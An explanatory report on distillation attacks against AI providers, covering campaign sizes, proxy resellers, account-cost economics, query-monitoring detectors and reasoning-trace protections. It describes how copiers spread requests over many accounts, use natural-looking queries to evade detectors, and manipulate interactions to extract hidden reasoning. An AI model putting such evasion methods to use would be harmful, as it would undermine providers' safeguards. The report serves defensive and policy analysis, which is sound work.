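Anthropic also counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 by the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. At its July pace, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to match the whole campaign that Anthropic reported in February.

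Some of these requests came from real users, so they had the variety of ordinary use. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' past sessions through Claude.

*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes an extraction operation that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern, and by 28 July, when it stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but it wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the link, citing security.

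The request counts in these reports are probably more reliable than the names of the senders. A provider can count suspicious requests in its own logs, although it has to decide which ones belong to a campaign. Identifying who sent them through a reseller takes more inference, and the providers have published little that others could use to check it.

### What each account did

The table shows the average number of exchanges per account for each campaign where the providers reported both totals. Those totals are rounded, and many are minimums.

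| Accused and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 | – |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 270 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 | 860 |
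| Zhipu, one operation over 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 2,820 | 282 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests over 10 days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 | 6 |
| Moonshot and possibly others, on OpenAI's models, 24–25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 | 2 |

At 2,000 output tokens each, 670 answers come to 1.34 million tokens. Anthropic's entry-level rate limit for Sonnet 5.5 is 400,000 output tokens a minute, so an account could generate them all in under four minutes. They would cost about $13, far below the monthly quota of $500. A cap of 335 requests per account would have halved the number of answers collected in the February campaigns. But it would also have stopped the contract company on its first working day of the month, because its lawyers summarise about 500 contracts a day.

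No cap at all could catch someone who sends four prompts in two days. OpenAI caught these users because their prompts resembled one another.

Some use was heavier than the averages suggest. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure came from "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 each. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account would have generated about $17 of output at Sonnet 5.5's price and the same assumed length. An account that kept this up for a month would slightly exceed the entry-level quota, and Alibaba was using Anthropic's more expensive Opus models. Quotas may therefore have been one reason it needed thousands of accounts. Caps set a minimum number of accounts for a large campaign, but a copier who can get accounts cheaply will get that many.

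### The resellers behind the accounts

Most of the accounts in these campaigns came through proxy networks, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some businesses provide accounts, phone verification or payment, the station forwards requests, and smaller resellers find customers. Few participants run more than one or two of these stages. When a provider bans a station's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

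The customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in places where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. Copiers are a small part of this market and didn't have to build it. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. In September, it reported that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

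Sharing a network also makes copying cheaper. Qian found that transfer stations usually charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. At a 90% discount, MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would cost $26,000 instead of $260,000. The stations keep their prices low partly by using free sign-up credit, educational discounts and flat-price plans split between several people, and sometimes by using stolen cards.

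According to Qian, researchers at Germany's CISPA institute audited 17 such services and found that many substituted weaker models for the ones customers had paid for. A supposed Gemini 2.5 model scored 37% on a medical test where the official service scored almost 84%. Copiers who buy access this way risk training on the wrong model's answers, so they have to check what they receive.

The stations can also save and sell their customers' exchanges. In May, Qian could not verify that they did this systematically. Anthropic has since reported that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the exchanges for training.

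A company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations with a model needs no accounts and sends no requests. The provider's limits apply to the people who had those conversations, and each of them may be using the model normally.

### The price of another account

A copier who opens accounts directly faces a simple sum:

total cost = (accounts × cost per account) + (tokens × price per token)

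Suppose each account costs *a* and produces *q* tokens before a quota or a ban stops it. The copier needs one account for every *q* tokens, so at a price of *p* per token, each token really costs

p + a/q

A cap therefore acts like a surcharge on copying. The surcharge is large only if accounts are expensive or produce little before they stop.

Account prices vary widely. In 2025, ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found Claude Pro subscriptions on sale for about $27 a month when Anthropic charged $20, a markup of $7 that also covered a private network connection. For an identity that has to pass a biometric check, Qian uses Worldcoin as a comparison. Worldcoin identifies people by scanning their irises, and scans sold on the black market for under $30. Older research suggests that a Google account with a verified phone number cost about 15 cents. The table applies these three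 prices to a campaign with a token bill of $260,000.

| Spending per account before it stops | Accounts needed | Extra cost at $0.15 each | Extra cost at $7 each | Extra cost at $30 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 520 | $78 | $3,640 | $15,600 |
| $100 | 2,600 | $390 | $18,200 | $78,000 |
| $13 | 20,000 | $3,000 | $140,000 | $600,000 |

With a $500 quota, even a $30 identity adds only 6% to the copier's bill. An identity would have to cost $500 to double the bill. Lowering the quota to $30 would also double it with a $30 identity, but the contract company spends $240 a month and would have to go elsewhere.

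A fast ban works better because it affects only the banned accounts. If a provider could stop each copying account after $13 of use while leaving honest customers with a $500 limit, having to buy a $30 identity for each account would more than triple the copier's total cost. The February accounts averaged about $13 of use, but that may be because they were banned early or because the copiers chose to spread their work thinly.

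When a provider gives free credit to lightly checked accounts, copiers can pay less by spreading their requests over more accounts. According to Qian, resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 sign-up credit. At Sonnet 5.5's price, $5 buys 500,000 output tokens, so the credit from 52,000 new accounts would cover all 26 billion tokens.

### Five accounts on one phone number

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A common defence is to require something scarce for each identity, such as a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* how far defenders can overestimate an attacker's costs when several identities can share the same resource.

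Their main example uses published prices from 2013 and 2014 for Google accounts. A code that verifies one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could verify at least five. Each account also needed about 0.6 cents of other work that accounts couldn't share. An honest person with one account would buy a code and pay 14.6 cents in all. Someone opening many accounts would buy SIM cards:

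| | Cost per account | Cost of 60 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One code for each account | 14.6 cents | $8.74 |
| Five accounts on a 42-cent card | 9.0 cents | $5.38 |
| Five accounts on a 14-cent card | 3.4 cents | $2.02 |

A provider that assumed one number per account would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

Charging more for verification can make this worse. If codes went up by a cent, honest people would pay it and the attacker, who uses SIM cards, would pay nothing extra. Limiting how many accounts can share a number works better. With 42-cent cards and a limit of three, each account's share of the card is 14 cents, the same as a code, so the attacker saves nothing by sharing and someone with one account pays no more than before. With 14-cent cards, the limit has to be one. (People with good reasons to keep several accounts on one number would lose out,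 and the model leaves out their costs.)

Loosening such a limit lowers an attacker's costs. In 2023, Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, raised the number of relay servers it allowed at one address. Maleki and colleagues calculate that raising the limit from two to eight cut the cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with a relay.

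The same reasoning applies to payment cards, postal addresses and devices. But correcting a fourfold error matters little when the resource is this cheap. Even at 14.6 cents each, 24,000 accounts would cost about $3,500, roughly 1% of the estimated $320,000 of output in the February campaigns. Limits on sharing become useful when the resource is hard to replace, such as a verified person or an established company.

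### Costs that fade with time

The same team's November paper, *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), deals with how long identities last. A one-time cost *K* spread over *T* months is *K*/*T* a month, so a $30 identity that survives for ten months costs $3 a month. The team also points out that limiting new registrations slows the arrival of identities but doesn't restrict how many are active at once. A patient attacker can therefore build up a stock of them.

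They argue that the cost of keeping *s* identities active for *T* periods should grow in proportion to *s* × *T*. A one-off $30 charge on each of 1,000 accounts totals $30,000 however long the copier keeps them, whereas a monthly $30 charge would total $360,000 over a year.

Their own proposal avoids payments. In each period, every identity has to complete a new calculation by a common deadline. The calculation runs step by step, so extra processors can't speed it up, and one processor core can keep only about one identity active. This might suit an open network, but it looks weak for a model provider because the computing costs less than a cent per identity per month, and a company that trains large models has plenty of processors.

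A recurring fee fits better. Maleki and colleagues object that fees require a payment system and tie identities to financial accounts, but AI providers already bill their customers. But the fee would have to be separate from the price of tokens. When OpenAI asks a customer to buy $500 of credit before raising its quota, a copier loses nothing, because it can spend the credit on answers it wanted anyway. A separate fee of $30 a month would be an eighth of the contract company's bill, and it would put off many students and hobbyists.

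Bans are again the more selective tool. A copier whose accounts last two weeks on average has to pay for new identities every two weeks, while honest customers pay once.

### Limits on whoever pays

Defenders of caps can reply that extra accounts help only if the provider treats each one as a separate customer. If the provider recognised that 1,000 accounts belonged to one copier and gave them one shared allowance, MiniMax's campaign would again take 226 days.

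Providers already apply many limits to an organisation instead of a key. They can extend these limits across accounts with different names by looking for shared payment details, internet addresses and patterns of use. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against them together. It also refuses to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms in countries it excludes, wherever they operate. A copier can try to get around such a rule by using a shell company with undisclosed ownership, like MiniMax's.

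Resellers are harder to handle, because a shared allowance would cover all of a network's users. The provider may be willing to cut them all off, since resale breaks its rules anyway. But it then has to find the network again when the network returns with new accounts, and if those accounts use stolen cards, the payment records point to many unrelated cardholders.

### Making new accounts wait

A slowly growing quota would also raise the number of accounts a copier needs. If the quota started at $10 a month and doubled each month, a copier would need 26,000 accounts, instead of 520, to spend $260,000 in the first month. By the sixth month the quota would be $320, and 813 accounts would be enough.

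The wait delays a copier's first campaign by half a year, a long time when new models appear every few months. It hinders a copier who keeps old accounts in reserve much less, because those accounts can query each new model on the day it comes out.

Slow quota growth works best with bans, because a banned account loses months of accumulated quota. But the contract company would have to wait until its sixth month to process its 10,000 contracts. A thief with an established customer's key would skip the wait, and Anthropic reports that proxy services often use stolen keys.

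### Checking who the customer is

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It now asks for these when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. It had already tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often. OpenAI also improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

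Spreading requests over many accounts depends on cheap identities, and identity checks raise the price of one from cents to perhaps tens of dollars. If the provider also refuses to verify the same person twice, copiers must pay that price for every account and find a new person to replace each banned account.

Qian doubts that the checks will work. Forgers can produce convincing documents and video, and where forgeries fail, agents recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check. Those people's faces may later be linked to bank fraud committed by someone else. Qian also mentions using Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering a check.

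Even a perfect identity check identifies only the account holder. If that person resells access, the provider still doesn't know who is sending the requests. Checking everyone would catch more resellers, but millions of honest customers would have to hand over their documents, so providers check only after they notice something suspicious.

### Comparing records between companies

A copier can also divide its work among several providers and the clouds and aggregators that resell their models. The US agencies report that Chinese companies do this deliberately, and that their software switches to another route when one is blocked. Each provider or reseller then sees only a fraction of the campaign.

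This is why the agencies want companies to compare records. If one company bans a network and shares the signs that identified it, the others can stop the same network before it has copied much. In the sum above, this reduces the number of tokens each account produces before it is stopped, on every service at once.

AI companies already share some information. Other companies helped confirm some of Anthropic's February attributions, and Anthropic passes technical indicators to AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Anthropic also backed sharing threat intelligence with the US government in its June letter, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about the July campaign, and said that other companies' models had the same weakness.

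When defences are uneven, copiers can switch to less protected models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's computer security skills because the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought weaker.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban on access, because too many people will pay for American models. Just Security likewise calls private defences only "triage" as long as companies that copy successfully face no penalty. It proposes sanctions on those companies, starting with export restrictions, and later on the operators of proxy networks. These penalties would apply whatever the price of an account. Uren thinks penalising particular companies is more promising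 than technical barriers, but doubts that Washington will risk its relations with Beijing to do it. In June, to protect those relations, the US government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

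## Telling extraction from heavy honest use

A provider can't tell a copier from a busy customer by token counts alone, and a copier with enough accounts can keep the count on each one low. But the provider can also see what its customers ask. Anthropic and several groups of researchers argue that providers should look for patterns in requests across accounts instead of judging customers only by volume. On this view, 1,000 small accounts that all send variations of one mathematics prompt are cause for alarm, while one company that sends a million contracts a month to be summarised is not. However, honest customers also send repetitive requests in bulk, which makes such patterns harder to judge.

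### Why a single extraction prompt looks ordinary

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had often seen in campaigns to copy its models. It begins, "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge", and asks for conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest consultancy could send the same prompt. It looked suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

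Copiers' prompts look ordinary because copiers want the same answers as honest customers. Someone training a copy to summarise contracts has to ask for summaries of contracts. A few requests are more revealing, such as DeepSeek's instruction to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Anthropic has built a detector for these requests, but a teacher preparing worked solutions might make much the same request.

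In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested how well a provider can detect extraction by judging queries one at a time, using DATE, a method for spotting unusual text. Given one extraction query and one honest query, DATE ranked the extraction query as more unusual 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

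*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes an early detector for image classifiers that measures the distances between a client's queries. Attackers who lacked real images made new ones by altering old ones in steps of a chosen size, so many of their queries lay at almost the same distance from an earlier query. The distances between honest clients' images varied more and roughly followed a bell curve.

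PRADA processes each client's images as they arrive:

1. The model assigns the new image to a class, such as "stop sign".
2. The detector measures the distance from this image to each one it has stored for the same client and class, and adds the smallest distance to a list.
3. If that distance is large enough, the detector stores the new image too. Leaving out near-duplicates saves memory.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, the detector drops extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the rest follow a bell curve. A score below a set threshold raises an alarm.

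On a model that read handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. Detection was harder on a model that recognised traffic signs. The threshold that caught all four attacks there had a false positive rate of only 0.1%, but that figure excludes honest clients such as a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The car's near-identical pictures set off many false alarms.

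Juuti and colleagues conceded that an attacker could evade PRADA by splitting the queries among enough clients. PRADA also works poorly on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied its original procedure to language-model queries, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

### Comparing a window of queries with honest traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's detector tests whether a window, a batch of 1,500 queries, resembles honest traffic as a whole. The queries can come from one account or many, and the detector ignores their order and who sent them.

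A small language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the window and a sample of past honest queries. If the honest sample has *m* embeddings, x₁ to xₘ, and the window has *n*, y₁ to yₙ, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

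The function *k* measures how similar two embeddings are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity between two queries in the honest sample, and the second is the same average for the window. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity between a query from the sample and a query from the window. If both batches come from the same mix of topics, the three averages are roughly equal and the result is close to zero.

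The table shows this with invented numbers. The copier's mathematics questions resemble one another more than honest queries do, and resemble honest queries less.

| Average similarity | Honest window | Copier's window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the honest sample | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Within the window | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Between the two | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| MMD² | 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

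The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. It compares two random batches of honest queries, repeats this 1,000 times, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. It then compares each new window with 20 honest batches and flags the window if the average score is above the threshold.

A 95% threshold should give a false positive rate of 5%, and Liu, Guo and Dong got 5.3% with a single comparison batch. Averaging over 20 batches, which smooths out chance differences, lowered the rate to 0.3%.

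### Results with 1,500-query windows

Liu, Guo and Dong tested 14 pairs of attacker and honest query sets. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, or text derived from Wikipedia. Their queries made up between a twentieth and all of a window of queries.

| Attackers' share of the window | Attackers' queries | MMD² compared with a window of attackers only | Windows flagged |
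| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 375 | 6.25% | 100% |
| 10% | 150 | 1% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 75 | 0.25% | 59.0% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

The third column follows from the formula because MMD² is, on average, proportional to the square of the attackers' share. In the invented example above, a 10% share would reduce the score from 0.40 to 0.004. A large window can still reveal a difference this small because chance variation shrinks as the window grows. In a further test on five of the pairs, with attackers at 5%, the detector caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows.

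Results varied widely between pairs around the 59% average. At a 5% share, the detector caught every window that contained the templated questions, but only 4% of those that mixed Wikipedia-derived text into two sets of honest reading-comprehension questions. Most of the honest traffic came from research datasets with one narrow task each, such as film reviews or news. A real provider's traffic is more varied and changes from week to week, so the 0.3% rate may not hold there.

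The detector also depends on a clean sample of honest traffic. When attackers' queries made up 5% of that sample, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows and almost none of the windows in which attackers sent 5% of the queries. A provider that has already served attackers for months can't assume that its old logs contain only honest traffic.

### Copiers who ask natural questions

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the MMD paper, gave the detector a harder test. The attackers used SeqKD, whose queries are mostly real chat requests, and QEDKS, which generates its own. The benchmark also tested PRADA and SEAT, a detector that counts pairs of very similar queries.

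| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged | QEDKS windows flagged | Honest windows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT caught every window of generated questions, but the natural-looking ones were largely indistinguishable from honest traffic.

This test was small, with 50 queries per window, 20 windows for each attack and only four honest windows, so PRADA's 25% false positive rate represents a single window. In a typical SeqKD window, only about ten queries came from question sets. The rest were real chats, which diluted the signal much as honest traffic would. Windows of 1,500 queries might have revealed more, but no window size would expose a copier whose requests all matched honest traffic.

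A copier who evades detection may learn less. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a small student model on the data from several simulated campaigns and measured its gains in school mathematics. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave the student at most 42% of the gain from an easily detected one. This result comes from one small model and one benchmark. Khilar did not simulate companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could forward their own users' natural questions, but thinks monitoring queries alone may be unable to detect this.

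### Ten hostile windows in 10,000

When copying is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows, of which 10 contain copying. A false positive rate of 0.3% on the other 9,990 gives about 30 false alarms, and the detector can find at most 10 true cases, so at most about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

| Attackers' share of the 10 hostile windows | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
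| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 30 | 24% |
| 5% | 5.9 | 30 | 16% |

The false positive rate matters more here than the detection rate. Another method in Liu, Guo and Dong's comparison, based on Mahalanobis distance, caught 70.5% of the windows with a 5% attacker share, compared with 59%. But it wrongly flagged 14.2% of honest windows, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms for seven true ones.

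MMD did worse on real chat logs. Khilar set it to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6% because the topics people ask about change from week to week.

A flagged account is more likely to be a copier when copying is common. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a provider's report that its classifiers have banned tens of thousands of copying accounts, often within two hours of an account starting work, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If such a classifier checked a million honest accounts and 25,000 copying ones, and caught half the copiers, it would flag 12,500 copiers and fewer than 1,000 honest customers.

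### Pooling accounts that never fill a window

The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure sent an average of about 670 requests each, and an account with that average volume would not fill a 1,500-query window. A smaller window would miss weak signals, so the provider has to pool several accounts, and the result depends on which accounts it pools.

Suppose 24,000 of a million accounts are copying the model, and every account sends the same number of queries. A window drawn at random would contain about 2.4% copying queries, and MMD² would be about 0.06% of its value for a pure attack. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive when copiers made up 2.5% of accounts or less. If the provider instead pooled three accounts that shared a payment card, and all three belonged to the copier, their 2,010 requests would fill a window with only copying queries.

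A flagged window also doesn't show which customer is responsible. If copiers supplied 10% of it, the other 1,350 queries came from honest people.

Khilar's monitor partly avoids this problem by looking for groups of accounts whose topics differ from normal traffic in the same way. In 17 weeks of chat logs not used in its design, three versions caught simulated campaigns based on a public mathematics dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In earlier tests, methods that checked one account at a time caught almost none. But the copying accounts made up at least 14% of each window, far more than a large provider would face.

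Once a provider has identified some of a campaign's accounts, it can use their timing to find others. In Khilar's example, eight programs share 40 API keys. Each program waits for an answer before sending its next request on another key, so the total number of requests in progress never exceeds eight and stays much steadier than it would for 40 unrelated customers. Given a fifth of a group's keys, this method ranked most of the others above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes.

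A legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys produces the same pattern. Timing shows that accounts share software, but "not why".

### Honest groups that look like copiers

Ordinary customers also coordinate, often without knowing it. Hundreds of students submit the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Khilar argues that a monitor can detect an extraction campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week.

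Companies that test models are the hardest honest users to tell from copiers. Both send standard questions in bulk, but testers use the answers to score the model. When Khilar simulated an honest team running a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts, the three versions of the monitor flagged the team in 87% to 100% of weeks, about as often as they caught copying. Testers and copiers can send identical requests, so the provider needs other evidence, such as who the customer is and what it does with the answers.

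### What a flag should trigger

A provider can lower a flagged customer's limit, review the account or ban it.

| Response | If the customer is copying | If the customer is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower limit | Copying slows, unless other accounts take over | Some requests fail on busy days |
| Human review | Staff may find linked accounts, but copying continues meanwhile | Staff spend time and may read confidential prompts |
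| Ban | Copying through that account stops | The customer's product stops working |

If only a quarter of flags are right, a provider that bans every flagged customer cuts off three honest customers for each copier. This makes sense only if stopping one copier is worth more than the harm to all three. Lowering a flagged customer's rate limit does much less harm, so weaker evidence can justify it.

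The contract company produces about 400,000 output tokens on a working day, so a temporary limit of 800,000 a day would let it work as normal. If 1,000 copying accounts each got that allowance, they could still produce 26 billion tokens, the estimated size of MiniMax's campaign, in 33 days. Making them share one allowance would stretch this to 89 years, but the same rule would nearly shut out 1,000 unrelated customers if the provider linked them by mistake.

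Lower limits can also produce evidence of extraction. Khilar proposes slowing a flagged group at randomly chosen times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also wrongly flagged honest teams with automatic backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The version with twelve weekly periods took about three months.

Human review is practical for a short list. At an hour each, the 40 alarms in the base-rate example would take one person a working week. Reviewing every ban is much less practical. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for violations of all kinds, which is nearly 7,900 a day.

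Review also takes time, and the copier keeps any answers already collected. In Khilar's simulations, the student model had improved by 8.8 points by the first weekly alarm, out of the 15.9 it would have gained from 10,000 queries. A temporary limit can reduce further copying during the review. An immediate ban would reduce it more, but could cut off an honest customer before anyone had time to correct the mistake.

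An unverified complaint shows what such a mistake could look like. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an anonymous Hacker News post of 24 November. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trained no models, and the writer suspected that its automated benchmarks had caused the alarm. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. The benchmark explanation is at least plausible, because Khilar's monitor also flagged simulated benchmark runs.

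Liu, Guo and Dong recommend human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal. A company in this position could show a reviewer its test scripts and explain why it runs them, but it would struggle to prove within a day that nobody there was training a model on the answers.

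## The case for making answers less useful to a copier

A provider that can't tell a copier from a busy customer can still control what its answers contain. If a student model learned half as much from each answer, a copier would need roughly twice as many answers, and honest customers would keep their full quotas. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less effective for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

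This is possible only where copiers and customers want different things. The contract company wants a correct summary, while a copier also wants to know how the model arrived at it and to collect many varied answers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Most customers don't need the full reasoning trace, so providers can hide or summarise it with little harm to those customers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic tested how much summarising hurts a copier. A student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarised traces.

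The student therefore solved about 43 more problems when trained on full traces than on summaries. The paper doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is hard to say what share of the gain the summaries removed. But a student that solves 359 of the 500 problems is still useful for programming, and hiding the trace doesn't protect the finished code.

In a long conversation the model needs its earlier reasoning, even when that reasoning is hidden from the customer. Anthropic's API therefore returns the trace encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back unread with the next request. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that copiers have obtained protected reasoning without breaking the encryption, by manipulating their interactions with models.

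### Rules for sending a trace back

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two checks that the company introduced in response. The conversation check rejects a request containing a trace if the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model wrote the trace. The account check allows only the account that produced a trace, or one linked to it, to reuse it.

| Models | Conversation check | Account check |
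| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most copying there. A copier with a reserve of old accounts could therefore avoid the conversation check on some models, but not on Fable 5.2. Anthropic also stops older models from reading traces that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 produced, because older models may have weaker safeguards.

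The account check makes a ban more damaging to a copier. Before, a banned copier could move its saved conversations to a new account and carry on. Now the API drops the reasoning from conversations moved this way. The check also protects honest customers' privacy, because a stranger who gets a leaked conversation can't use its reasoning.

The conversation check causes more trouble for honest developers, who often have good reasons to edit a conversation. Their software may shorten old messages to save tokens, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a job. They can tell the API to drop the affected traces instead of returning an error, but the model may have to repeat some reasoning. If the contract company did this and the model wrote an extra 2,000 tokens for each of 10,000 contracts, it would cost $200 at Sonnet 5.5's price, on top of the usual $240.

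Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. It offers features for shortening conversations and changing tools midway, so that developers don't have to edit earlier messages. Developers who update their software may also save money, because the API can reuse cached text more often when earlier messages stay the same.

### The reported fall in copied reasoning

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. These methods include the trace rules, account bans, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. The figure covers all of these together, so it doesn't show how much each one achieved.

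Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, and a copier could still be collecting millions of them.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic estimated the reduction from the activity of copiers it had identified on its own platform. This leaves out copiers it didn't find. If some copiers learned to hide better, measured extraction would fall even though they were still extracting reasoning. It would also fall if copiers moved to another company's models, as Zhipu partly did. That would be a success for Anthropic, but the copiers would still get their data.

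Even a 99% reduction can leave plenty for copying a narrow skill. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges between May and July had yielded 1,000 reasoning tokens. One per cent of the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, more than 12 times the estimated output behind s1.

Radar Digital adds that Anthropic hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last. The reduction is large enough that the defences probably had a substantial effect, but they had been running for only weeks or months.

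Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, the contract company could expect fewer than 10 wrongly blocked summaries among its 10,000 a month. An agent's task is more likely to be interrupted because it takes many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a task of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on customers whose requests resemble a copier's.

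Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged customers for some blocked requests, including those blocked in error, but only where the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive and costs a typical honest customer very little, though a customer whose request is wrongly blocked still doesn't get an answer.

许 reports that the policy also cost Anthropic "meaningful" revenue, because the company refused trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens cost $2 million as input and $10 million as output.

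### What further training can recover

A student model's score immediately after distillation may understate what the copier has gained. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test defences at this stage, but a real copier would then train the student with reinforcement learning. They found that some defences that looked effective at first failed after this step.

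Javaheri and colleagues also tested the idea on existing closed models. Simple attacks using data that is easy to get from current APIs improved the student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct even an approximate trace.

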